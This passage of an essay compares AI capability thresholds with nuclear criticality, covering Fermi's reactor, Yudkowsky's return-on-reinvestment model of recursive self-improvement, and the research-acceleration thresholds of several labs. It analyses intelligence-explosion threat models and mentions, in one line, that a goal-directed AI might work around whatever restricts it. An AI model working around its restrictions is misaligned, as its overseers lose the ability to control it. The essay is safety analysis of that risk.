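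Fermi knew about both prompt and delayed neutrons and predicted when the neutron level would begin to climb without stopping. His reactor stood in the middle of a major city and had few of the visible precautions expected today. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that understanding the physics prevented a disaster, and that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well. They admit that Fermi could have been wrong, and bring up Castle Bravo themselves.

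The margin in the story lies above criticality, between a controllable reactor and one whose power rises too fast to control, so it differs from the margins that keep stored fuel below k = 1. The story also doesn't show that AI has a similarly narrow boundary.

The argument about understanding is harder to dismiss, but nuclear history supports only part of it. Hanford's designers understood fission well and still failed to foresee the effect of xenon, and spare fuel channels saved the reactor. Margins are useful because good theories have gaps. But the designers already knew from theory that the number of fuel channels mattered, while AI developers are less sure which quantity needs a margin.

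### Two meanings of criticality

People who write about AI use "critical" in two senses. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a level of ability at which a model could open new routes to severe harm. The other sense, which is closer to the physics, is improvement that sustains itself because AI helps to build better AI. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this recursive self-improvement, and uses the term even for the stage at which people still do almost all the work.

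Yudkowsky compared self-sustaining improvement with the Chicago reactor in an essay, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, and developed the idea in his 2013 paper. In the paper, k stands for the return on reinvestment, or how much further improvement results when AI puts its gains into improving AI. He described three possibilities:

| Return on reinvestment | Result | Argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Progress fizzles out | Each further gain takes far more work than the last |
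| Slightly above 1 | Steady growth, as in the world economy | No single AI contributes more than a tiny part of all research |
| Far above 1, with little delay | An "intelligence explosion" | An AI can rewrite its own software or obtain more computers without waiting for new chip factories |

Yudkowsky wrote that he did not intend an argument by analogy. He pointed out that an AI with goals might work around whatever was restricting it, whereas uranium does not push a control rod back out.

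A capability margin is the distance between two levels of ability, so it does not measure how much further improvement each improvement produces. If each improvement led to another 0.9 times as large, the total gain would approach ten times the first improvement. If the ratio were 1 or more, the total would have no limit. A test of hacking ability can't distinguish these cases. A model could pass a hacking threshold while contributing little to AI research, and a model below every misuse threshold could still speed up research a great deal.

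The return is also a property of the whole research effort, including its staff, computers and experiments, rather than of one model, so the same model could contribute to fast growth in one company and slow growth in another. The return may also change as AI improves. In Fermi's reactor, which ran at very low power, k stayed almost the same while the number of neutrons grew, but in AI research the growing quantity is ability, which may itself raise the return.

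Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closer to the second meaning, because it concerns whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. But a doubled pace doesn't establish that the return is above 1, since the doubling could be a one-time gain or an early stage of runaway growth. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is compatible with both.

Self-sustaining improvement would still affect ordinary capability margins, because a margin based on the earlier pace of improvement could become too small for every dangerous skill, including those unrelated to AI research.
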